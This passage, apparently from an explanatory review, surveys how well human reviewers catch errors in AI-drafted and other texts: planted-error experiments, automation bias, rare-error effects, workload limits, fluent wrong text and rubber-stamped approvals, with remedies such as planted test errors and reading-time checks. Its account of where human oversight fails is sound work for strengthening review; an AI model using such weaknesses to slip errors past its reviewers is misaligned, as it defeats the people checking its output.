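*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment, shows how much the catch rate depends on the kind of error. Its 2,784 participants, recruited online, checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect, using the rules for a valid figure printed at the bottom of the screen.

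The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without using AI, and modelled the errors on ones that language models had made in earlier work. All participants saw the same ten tables. The first three statements were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the rest, to test whether first impressions mattered. The performance measures cover the other seven statements, four of which were wrong.

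Participants did a source check, with both the table and the rules on screen. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented values, such as a number with two digits confused, and about 77% of values that were in the table but belonged to another year or scope. When finding the error meant understanding one of the rules, they caught only 31%.

Poor understanding also led participants to reject correct figures. The AI's figure in the BlackBerry table was right, but recognising this required knowing two methods of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. With so few tables, it is hard to separate the difficulty of a type of error from the difficulty of the table it appeared in. But the gap between 82% and 31% is large, and both figures come from the same participants.

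Overall, participants judged about two-thirds of the seven statements correctly. A person who marked all seven as incorrect without reading them would have scored 57%.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree with the AI. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. They made fewer corrections and missed more errors than the others, as one would expect if people avoid extra effort. Yet their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct values. Someone who suspects a figure but can't find a better one may drop the objection, sometimes rightly. The difference in accuracy disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics, but the reductions in corrections and false rejections remained.

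Whether such a requirement is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a table of emissions, accepting a wrong number and discarding a right one may do similar damage. In a reply about a child with ketoacidosis, missing an error is far worse than making a needless edit, so anything that discourages corrections is dangerous even if it leaves accuracy unchanged.

Offering a 75 pence bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, on top of a £1.95 payment, had no meaningful effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed too hard to win. The first three statements made no difference either, but three statements are too few to rule out that months with a reliable tool would change how people check it.

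Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct values. The pattern held after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Participants who had not taken the survey performed about as well as those who liked AI most, so an organisation that recruits reviewers without asking about their attitudes should probably expect the lower catch rate. The survey can't show that scepticism caused the better checking, and the experiment gives no evidence that a manager could make reviewers more sceptical by asking them to be.

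Specialists who check short texts in their own field can do better than any of these groups. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment in which researchers planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups in a set of 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones, including trainees, caught 80.0%. The fastest reader took about 25 seconds per report. Some such errors are visible in the text alone, as when a report describes the left kidney and then draws a conclusion about the right one.

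### Errors of method in research papers

The largest trials with planted errors in long documents come from the BMJ, a medical journal. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of clinical trials, disguised their origin and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Over several months they sent the papers to the journal's reviewers, 609 of whom had agreed to take part. Two researchers counted the major errors identified in each review without knowing who had written it.

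A later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Dropout may explain part of the small rise, because reviewers who left the trial after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who continued.

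Some of the reviewers received training between the first and second papers, either a full-day workshop or exercises to do at home. They found about three errors each in the second paper, compared with 2.13 for reviewers without training. About six months after the training, the advantage was no longer statistically clear. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, likewise concludes that training may slightly improve error detection. Differences between individual reviewers look larger. In a JAMA study, Callaham found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws in a fictitious manuscript as poorly rated reviewers.

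A catch rate of 30% makes these reviewers sound less useful than they were. The untrained group found only 24% of the major errors in the second paper, but 76% of them recommended rejecting it. Finding two fatal errors is enough to stop a paper that has nine. If a reviewer has a chance *c* of catching each error, and the catches are independent of each other, the chance of catching at least one of *n* errors is

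1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *c* at 29%, the chance of catching at least one error is 95% for a paper with nine errors and 29% for a letter with one. The 95% is too high because real catches are not independent, since a careless reader tends to miss several errors in a row. Still, a reviewer who can send back a whole document is more likely to stop a draft with many errors than a draft with one, because catching any of them is enough. As AI drafts improve, more of the faulty ones will presumably have only one error.

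Reviewers may also stop listing a paper's faults once they have judged it unfit to publish. In an earlier BMJ trial, the median reviewer found two of eight planted errors, and nobody found more than five. One of those reviewers later wrote to Times Higher Education that the review's covering letter had named three fatal flaws and offered a closer look if the journal wanted one. The journal's count would have left out any other errors this reviewer had noticed.

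But stopping early can't account for most of the misses. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not recommend rejection, and so had no such reason to stop, reported fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often spotted biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to groups. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of those who did not.

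The reviewers in the 2004 trial knew the papers were part of a study. Some traced them to the published originals, then either assumed the papers were good or realised they had been tampered with and looked harder. In the earlier trial, one group did not know it was in an experiment. Reviewers in that group and a group that did know found a combined average of 1.9 errors, about the same as the other reviewers. This is some evidence that being watched does not explain the results.

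### Contradictions nobody planted

The one large test with natural errors suggests that reviewers find them no more easily than planted ones, so these experiments are probably not unfair to reviewers. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 people to examine the tables and figures of a published heart study for discrepancies, meaning statements that could not both be true. The study had already been through peer review and a further review by the journal after critics complained.

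The paper contained 39 discrepancies. One table gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. Another reported that an average had changed by −29.3 when it had gone from 1,546 to 1,539, a change of −7. Readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Even the discrepancy noticed most often was missed by 82% of readers. No reader noticed that the paper implied a patient had a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that has no negative values.

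Half the readers were medical students, which pulls the figures down, but the median among the others was also zero. More experienced readers who took at least the typical amount of time still found only 11.5% of the errors. Many readers apparently did not do what the researchers had asked. Afterwards, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both main tables. Others said they had been comparing the two groups of patients or thinking about the conclusions, as people normally do with a scientific paper.

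Cole and colleagues chose the study because it had so many discrepancies, so it is not typical. The total number of discrepancies is also uncertain. The researchers knew of 37 before they began, and their readers found two more. Researchers can count only the natural errors that somebody has found, and any discrepancy that everyone missed would make the catch rate even lower.

### Missing information

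Omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements because they leave nothing on the page for a reader to doubt. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, argues that the only way to find a precedent missing from an AI-drafted document is to redo the research, so reviewing the document can't reveal the gap even in principle. This is slightly overstated, because an experienced lawyer may remember the leading case on a question and notice that the draft never mentions it, though that relies on the lawyer's memory rather than on anything in the document.

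In AI-drafted medical notes, omissions appear to be the most common kind of error. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) wrote scripts based on 11 real consultations. Researchers playing patients and trainee doctors read them aloud while two commercial products took notes. Of the 44 draft notes, 31 contained errors. There were 127 errors in all, an average of 2.9 per note.

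| Kind of error | Product A | Product B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 55 | 33 | 88 |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Addition | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Wrong output | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | **66** | **61** | **127** |

Omissions made up 69% of the total, though the share was much higher for one product than for the other. Physicians at Davis also reported omissions more often than inventions in their own AI-drafted notes. Biro and colleagues point out that a doctor has to recall what the patient said to notice an omission, but can notice an addition just because it looks wrong in the note. Recall is harder if the doctor has seen several more patients before reviewing the note.

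Biro and Ratwani report that the doctors took about four and a half minutes to edit each note. Neither account of the simulation gives the number of errors that remained after editing. The simulation could not have measured a true catch rate, because the list of errors came from the trainee doctors' own reading of the drafts. Any omissions they failed to notice would be missing from the 127. The doctors had also just read the script aloud, so they remembered the conversation better than they would at the end of a clinic.

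*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects figures from experiments that measured human detection of omissions. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions, which the paper treats as an optimistic upper bound. In another, twelve radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could infer from the rest of the text. They found 61.8% on average, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%. In the experiment with replies to patients, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, but this is weak evidence because there were only four errors in total.

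A checklist of what a manuscript should report helps reviewers a great deal in spotting omissions. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, studied real omissions in 119 manuscripts submitted to medical journals between about 2015 and 2016. Two experienced researchers assessed whether each manuscript gave the essential details of a clinical trial, such as how patients were randomised and what harms occurred. Chauvin and colleagues then looked at the reviews the journals had received at the time. They also gave some training and an online checklist to junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial, and had one of them review each manuscript.

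The journals' reviewers flagged 20% of the items with missing details. The juniors flagged 86%, even though each worked alone and the study counted the combined comments of all the journal's reviewers for each manuscript. The juniors also raised more false alarms, flagging 39% of the complete items, compared with 23% for the journals' reviewers.

The juniors were better than the usual reviewers at telling incomplete items from complete ones, so a greater readiness to object does not explain their advantage. In the signal-detection terms used earlier, the juniors' *d′* was about 1.4. The usual reviewers' was about −0.1, so they were no more likely to question an item with missing details than a complete one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the usual reviewers, since nobody had asked them to go through the items one by one, and they may have seen gaps they did not think worth mentioning.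 The juniors had a single task, and their training may account for part of the result.

The checklist helped less when Chauvin and colleagues tested whether reviewers noticed that a trial's main outcome differed from the one in its public registration, which requires comparing two documents. The journals' reviewers caught 11% of these changes with a false-alarm rate of 2%, while the juniors caught 61% with a false-alarm rate of 23%. The *d′* values were 0.8 and 1.0 respectively, so the juniors caught more mostly because they were readier to object.

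### Catch rates compared

The table shows the main results for human reviewers. The rows differ in who reviewed, how long they had and what counted as a catch, so small differences between them mean little.

| Task | Kind of error | What the reviewer could compare with | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking extracted figures (Beck and colleagues) | Misspelt or invented value | Original table | 82% |
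| | Value from the wrong year or category | Original table | about 77% |
| | Value that breaks a rule | Original table and rules | 31% |
| Checking radiology reports (*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*) | Mixed, including spelling and left-right confusion | Not stated | 80–89% |
| Editing AI replies to patients (Biro and Ratwani) | Mixed, mostly clinical | Patient's message | about 33% |
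| Reviewing manuscripts (Schroter and colleagues) | Major errors of method | Manuscript alone | 29–33% |
| Reading a published trial (Cole and colleagues) | Natural contradictions | Other figures in the same paper | 5% |
| Reviewing trial manuscripts (Chauvin and colleagues) | Natural omissions, usual review | Manuscript alone | 20% |
| | Natural omissions, trained juniors | Checklist | 86% |
| Reviewing clinical text (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*) | Omissions | Source document | 50% |

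Surface errors, which a reader can find by matching one item against another, seem easier to catch than errors of substance. The best evidence is the experiment by Beck and colleagues, because the same people checked both kinds on the same sort of screen. But most of the physicians missed a misspelt medication name, and nearly all of Cole's readers missed contradictions that took only arithmetic to find. In both cases the error was somewhere in a longer text and the reader had to decide where to look, whereas Beck's participants had one number to check and a table beside it. Surface errors may therefore seem easier largely because the task showed the reader where to look, and a person who approves whole letters doesn't get that help.

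Reviewers who have only the draft struggle to spot omissions, and having the source helps less than one might hope. The checklist result suggests that reviewers miss many omissions because they aren't looking for the missing item, which is easier to fix than a lack of knowledge. But a checklist can cover only omissions that somebody has anticipated. It could remind a clerk to include the appeal deadline in every refusal letter, but it would not have prompted a physician to ask about one child's symptoms.

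No single rate from the table can be carried over to another workflow, because the overall rate depends on the mix of errors. If *w<sub>k</sub>* is the share of errors that are of kind *k*, and *c<sub>k</sub>* is the catch rate for that kind, then

*c* = Σ *w<sub>k</sub>c<sub>k</sub>*

If a team catches misspelt values and rule errors at the rates Beck and colleagues found, and the two kinds are equally common, it catches about 57% of errors overall. If a better model then misspells fewer values, so that nine errors in ten involve a rule, the overall rate falls to 36%, even though the team catches each kind of error at the same rate as before.

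The catch rate also determines how many more errors escape when the reviewer is removed. If nothing else would stop the errors, removing a reviewer who catches 82% of them raises the number that escape from 18 in every 100 to 100, more than five times as many. Removing a reviewer who catches a third raises it by half, from 67 to 100.

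## Why do reviewers let errors through?

Reviewers often miss errors they know enough to recognise. Any primary care physician knows the danger of diabetic ketoacidosis, yet 15 of the 20 in Biro and Ratwani's experiment let through a draft that ignored it. Reviewers miss such errors partly because a finished answer is already on the screen, and partly because most drafts are fine, there are many to check, and someone else may be checking too.

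### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found automation bias in beginners and experts, and in individuals and teams. It concluded that training and instructions could not prevent the bias.

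In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported less automation bias among people who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The effect probably depends on what people are accountable for, so a department that judges its reviewers on turnaround time may not get the same benefit.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports the most dramatic figures, from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers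 had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, and the figures may not carry over to a real product.

Clinicians resist bad advice better in some other settings. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary drugs.

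Training physicians to use chatbots does not remove the problem. A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their normal reference works and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians graded the reasoning without knowing who had received which version.

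The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot. If the three altered cases accounted for the entire unadjusted difference, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower in the second group.

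The trial had no group without AI and no group without training, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better on their own or whether the training reduced the harm. The physicians also had to write their own diagnosis, which takes more thought than approving a finished letter.

People defer to wrong answers from other people too. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, three marks away from the fair mark. A list beside the work said which of the five answers were right, so teachers could find the fair mark just by counting. When the fair mark was 8, teachers who thought a colleague had given the 5 ended up an average of 1.39 marks away from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 for those who thought an AI had given it. When the fair mark was 2, the supposed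 source of the 5 made no clear difference.

If the teachers had left the 5 alone, the gap would have been 3, so they removed only about half of the error, regardless of who had supposedly made it. Most of the failure therefore came from a general reluctance to depart from a number already on the page, and the AI label made it somewhat worse. (The paper's headline figure of a 22% larger gap uses a regression estimate of 0.30 marks, while the raw difference is 0.20.) Deference to the AI was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology, the kind of people an organisation might well pick first to review AI drafts.

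Warning people about AI errors helps them resist wrong suggestions, up to a point. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants sorted invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. An AI offered suggestions, and its mistakes were always of the same kind. Participants followed the wrong suggestions less when they had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when they had read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and biases also had some effect. But in the third experiment, people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone. People do this task well without help, so the result might differ for harder work.

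In an earlier study, the same two researchers found that people kept making the AI's characteristic mistake after its suggestions had stopped. A reviewer who reads the same misstated rule in forty letters may come to believe it.

Another approach is to have people form a judgment before they see the machine's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it first, especially when it came with an explanation written by a language model. Judging first is awkward when the output is a 300-word letter, because the reviewer would have to write the letter. It would be less work for the reviewer to read the customer's message and note what the answer must contain before opening the draft. These studies didn't test that version, but it resembles the checklist that helped junior reviewers find missing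 details in trial manuscripts.

### Missing what the machine left unmarked

Errors of omission matter most when an automated check runs before the human one, because reviewers may take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) measured this with a simple visual task. Participants looked for a T among L-like shapes on a cloudy background. In most of the experiments, a simulated model drew a box around what it had supposedly identified as the T, and participants knew that the boxes could be wrong.

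People searching images for a letter T found about 74% of the Ts without help from a model. When a model had drawn boxes on the image but missed the T, people were less likely to find it than those without help. If anything, this comparison understates the effect, because the people with boxes came from a pool of online workers with a better record. People with boxes did much better when the model had boxed an L in an image without a T, because they only had to look inside the box.

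Among participants whose model was right only half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67.0% of the images it got wrong, compared with 85.0% for those who estimated its accuracy correctly. Matzen and colleagues take this as a sign that the first group relied too heavily on the boxes. Searching less could also lead people to overestimate the model, since they would notice fewer of its mistakes.

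Highlighting can help reviewers catch errors, but only those where the model's confidence is low. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people used a language model to research a purchase. On a task that was difficult for the model, almost half made the wrong decision, and 60% had asked only one question before deciding. In a second experiment, colouring the answers according to the model's confidence significantly improved people's accuracy. But if the model states a wrong deadline with full confidence, the deadline stays uncoloured, and reviewers may check it less carefully than they would without the colouring.

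Telling reviewers where to look had mixed results. Matzen and colleagues told some participants that the images without a T were the most important to classify correctly, and these participants found more of the Ts the model had missed. Changing the emphasis did little to help people catch the opposite error, where the model had drawn a box around the wrong letter.

### When errors are rare

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for a tool among other objects, as an airport screener searches a bag. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30%. This is called the low-prevalence effect. People who almost never find anything give up sooner and become more inclined to answer "nothing there", even though the tools are no harder to see.

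False alarms fall at the same time, so a reviewer's record may look better while more errors get through. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed several experiments, including one in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and harmless. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion in advance.

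People seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare, even if targets overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A department whose drafts contain a fair number of errors overall may still see a wrong appeal deadline only once in a thousand letters.

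The most direct test with AI output is the second experiment by Matzen and colleagues, in which 208 people worked with simulated models that were right between 50% and 95% of the time. People's overall accuracy rose with the model's. But they were worse at noticing when the model had put a box around the wrong letter if it was right 95% of the time than if it was right half the time, even though this was the easiest error to check. At 95%, each person saw only two errors of that type, so the measurement is rough. A third experiment, with 587 people and models that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, also found a decline, but it could have been due to chance.

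Two other studies fit the pattern. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues) reports an experiment with 577 people in which an AI that drew diagrams had an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. The more errors people saw, the less they relied on it. Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess 44 job applications with good AI, poor AI or none. Recruiters with the good AI became careless and made worse decisions than the others, according to an account by Ethan Mollick quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024). Matzen's results don't support a claim that strong, since Matzen's participants did better overall as the model improved. None of these experiments used written drafts with an error rate as low as 1% or 2%.

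In an invented example, a better model cuts the draft error rate from 10% to 1%, and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 60% to 30% because errors have become so rare. Errors that get past the reviewer fall from 4 per hundred drafts to 0.7, so the people who receive the letters are better off. The reviewer now catches 0.3 errors per hundred drafts instead of 6. That is a twentieth as many, although the model's errors fell only to a tenth. As models make fewer errors, the loss from dropping review could therefore shrink faster than the error rate, unless the remaining errors are unusually harmful.

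Letting people take back an answer is one partial remedy. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), found that many misses happened because people had got used to answering fast. When they could correct their last response, they caught many of these mistakes. A short delay before an approved email is sent would give reviewers the same chance, but it would help only with errors they had half noticed.

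A more thorough remedy is to make errors less rare by adding known errors to the material under review. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on a commercial platform for labelling medical images. A fifth of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. A third of all the images people saw had a known answer, and people got feedback on those. When a fifth of the known-answer images also showed cancerous cells, people missed around 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells in the ordinary images. Raising that share to half, which raised the overall share of cancerous images from 20% to 30%, led people to miss fewer cancerous cells and raise more false alarms.

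In a workflow where 2% of drafts are wrong, a manager would need to add about nine faulty drafts to every hundred real ones to raise the share of faulty drafts to 10%. Reviewers would have about 9% more to read, and the software would have to block every planted draft from being released.

Asking more people and taking a majority vote helps only if each person is right more often than not. If everyone has the same chance *p* of spotting an error, and their judgments are independent, a majority of three spots it with probability

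*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

A majority vote of three independent reviewers catches more errors than a single reviewer if each catches more than half, and fewer if each catches less than half. The students who missed 51.1% caught 48.9%, so three of them voting independently would miss slightly more, about 51.7%. When Epping and colleagues simulated votes using the students' actual answers, the miss rate rose with group size.

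Asking for a probability in place of a yes or no preserves more of what people noticed. On the platform, reviewers as a group put their probabilities too low. Among images to which nine people gave an adjusted average of between 29% and 43%, roughly three-quarters were in fact cancerous. The researchers corrected this with the formula

ln[*f* / (1 − *f*)] = α ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] + β

where *p* is the group's probability, *f* is the corrected one, and the known-answer images supply α and β. With α at 1, for example, a β of about 1.7 turns 36% into 75%. After the correction the groups missed around 9% of cancerous cells, compared with 28% for groups of nine giving yes-or-no answers. But applying the correction only to individuals made their misses more frequent, and few organisations will have nine people read each letter.

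### Too much to read

Reviewers with more drafts than time must skip some or read them all less closely. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for proper review as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of drafts in a period, *L* the time each needs and *C* the reviewers' available time. If a team receives 800 letters a month that need 12 minutes each, it needs 160 hours. With 120 hours available, the team can cover three-quarters of the work at the intended depth. The approval log may still show 800 reviewed letters.

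Naito explains why such a shortage can last. When reviewers hurry, they catch a smaller share of errors, so an organisation may see fewer errors even as more escape. A manager who looks only at the errors caught could conclude that quality is improving.

The best evidence that time pressure changes verdicts comes from patent offices. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotion reduced the hours they had for each application. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that people grow complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention.

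Hiring more reviewers delays a shortage only briefly if the volume of drafts keeps growing. Assuming that the load grows 30% a year and the number of reviewers would otherwise stay the same, Naito calculates that doubling the number of reviewers postpones the shortage by only 2.6 years. Naito excludes workplaces such as hospitals, where the institution controls the caseload. Many correspondence teams are probably closer to a hospital than to a patent office in this respect.

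People can instead review only some of the work, but how well this works depends on choosing the right part. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. For both systems to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### Wrong text that reads well

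A reviewer who reads only the draft has to judge it by how it sounds, and language models write just as smoothly when they have the facts wrong. Naito cites research showing that people tend to judge text true when it is easy to process. Plausible citations and mostly correct summaries are among the things that get past users, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), which also warns that people may stop checking altogether once AI is accurate often enough. It is uncertain how much fluency adds to automation bias, because none of the studies reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* tested this directly.

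In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants agreed with 78.2% of a model's wrong answers and 67.2% of its correct ones when it gave neither sources nor an explanation. They were also more confident about the wrong answers and spent less time on them. The results suggest that people spend the least time on errors that match their own misconceptions. They don't mean that people generally prefer false answers, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

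Participants relied less on wrong answers when sources were shown beside the answers. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers, unless the explanations contained inconsistencies that people could notice. Research on other AI systems is also mixed. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. A reviewer can compare the draft with a source, whereas an explanation is more text from the same model. But the reviewer has to open the source for it to help. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted through peer review at two large computer science conferences in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented.

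Reviewers may catch more errors when they see arguments for both sides than when they see an explanation for only one. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants chose between two answers with the help of a language model that had already made a guess. Those who also saw arguments for each answer were more accurate when the guess was wrong, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated. Participants without the arguments got 69% right, significantly worse than the model alone, so on average their involvement made the answers worse.

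Reviewers can also miss errors in code, because a program can run without an error message and still do the wrong thing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in the result but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they had run generic checks instead of tests designed to reveal a particular fault. Someone reviewing a letter makes the same mistake by reading it for sense and spelling without checking the one date the reader will act on.

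### Someone else's responsibility

Reviewers may also check less carefully because they think the machine, or a colleague, has already made sure the work is accurate. After marking, the teachers in the Greek experiment rated the ability, fairness and responsibility of whoever had supplied the original 5. Higher ratings of the AI's ability and responsibility statistically accounted for more than half of their extra deference to its harsh marks. Because the ratings came afterwards, some teachers may have been justifying the marks they had just given.

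Adding a second reviewer can backfire if both relax. Take one reviewer who catches 60% of errors when working alone. Two such reviewers, checking independently, would together catch 84%. If each slackens to 35% because the other is there, together they catch about 58%, slightly less than the single reviewer did. In general, two equally good reviewers beat one with catch rate *c* only if each of them keeps a catch rate above

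1 − √(1 − *c*)

which is about 37% in this example. Real reviewers also tend to miss the same errors, which raises the threshold further. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that automation bias affects teams suggests that a second pair of eyes is no automatic cure.

Naming one person as responsible should help, given what Skitka and colleagues found, but only if that person has the time and authority to stop a draft. Naito mentions Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without meaningful control over it. Small rewards, at least, are no substitute, since a bonus made no meaningful difference in the experiment by Beck and colleagues.

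### Rubber-stamping

In some organisations these pressures combine until review turns into rubber-stamping. Even a diligent reviewer has little reason to read the next draft closely if the last two hundred were sound, a hundred more are waiting and nobody tells them about the errors that got through.

An extreme case predates AI-written drafts. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that software at Cigna, an American health insurer, selected claims for rejection and company doctors signed off on the rejections in batches. Over two months they rejected more than 300,000 claims, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is too little time to compare a claim with a patient's file. Cigna disputed the report's account of the process.

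Coding agents raise the same concern on a smaller scale, because many of them ask permission before they run a command or change a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests, and was concerned that people stop paying attention after so many prompts. That is plausible, but the approval rate doesn't prove it. Most requests are for things the user wants done, such as running the project's tests, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

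The same goes for drafts. If 2% are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98%. In general, with a draft error rate *e*, a catch rate *c* and a false rejection rate *f*, and assuming that each wrong draft has one error,

approval rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *c*)

Only the second term contains the catch rate, and that term hardly affects the total when *e* is small. Each of the three invented reviewers in the table receives 1,000 drafts, 20 of them wrong, and approves 980.

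| Reviewer | Wrong drafts stopped | Correct drafts stopped | Wrong drafts released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches half the errors | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stops 20 drafts at random | 0 or 1 | 19 or 20 | 19 or 20 |

An approval rate is informative when the organisation knows the draft error rate from another source. If an independent audit finds that 2% of drafts are wrong and a reviewer has approved all of the last 1,000, that reviewer has probably let about 20 wrong drafts through.

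Reviewers' own accounts don't help much in explaining why errors get through. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans, and about 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. That could mean anything from occasional to constant checking, and nobody observed whether they did it. The overseers of the coding agent were sincerely confident but still missed the defects.

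Planted errors give a better answer, and a fairly small number can identify the worst reviewers. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 26% would miss ten planted errors in a row only about one time in twenty, so someone who misses all ten is very probably catching less than that. Measuring a middling reviewer takes more planted errors, because even 12 catches out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The planted errors should also be of the kinds that matter, since a reviewer who never opens the source could pass a test made up of spelling mistakes.

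An even simpler test is to include an item that anyone who reads it will get right. Matzen and colleagues mixed in ten trials that just told participants which button to press, and they excluded anyone who got three or more wrong. They also excluded people whose accuracy on the real images was below 60%, the score from always answering "target present". In the first experiment, 21 of nearly 60 people failed these tests. Many had alternated between the two buttons or pressed the same one many times in a row. They were online workers on a $2 task, so the proportion is weak evidence about professional reviewers, but a log showing only that they had completed the trials would not have revealed the problem.

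Reading times can reveal rubber-stamping without planted material. Adults read roughly 240 words of English prose a minute, so a 300-word letter takes about 75 seconds. A reviewer who regularly approves such letters in five seconds has not read them. The threshold should depend on the task, because an author checking a summary of a story they finished ten minutes earlier can go faster. A long time is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the letter, since they may have left it open while doing something else. For a source check, recording whether the reviewer opened the source is more useful than recording the time.

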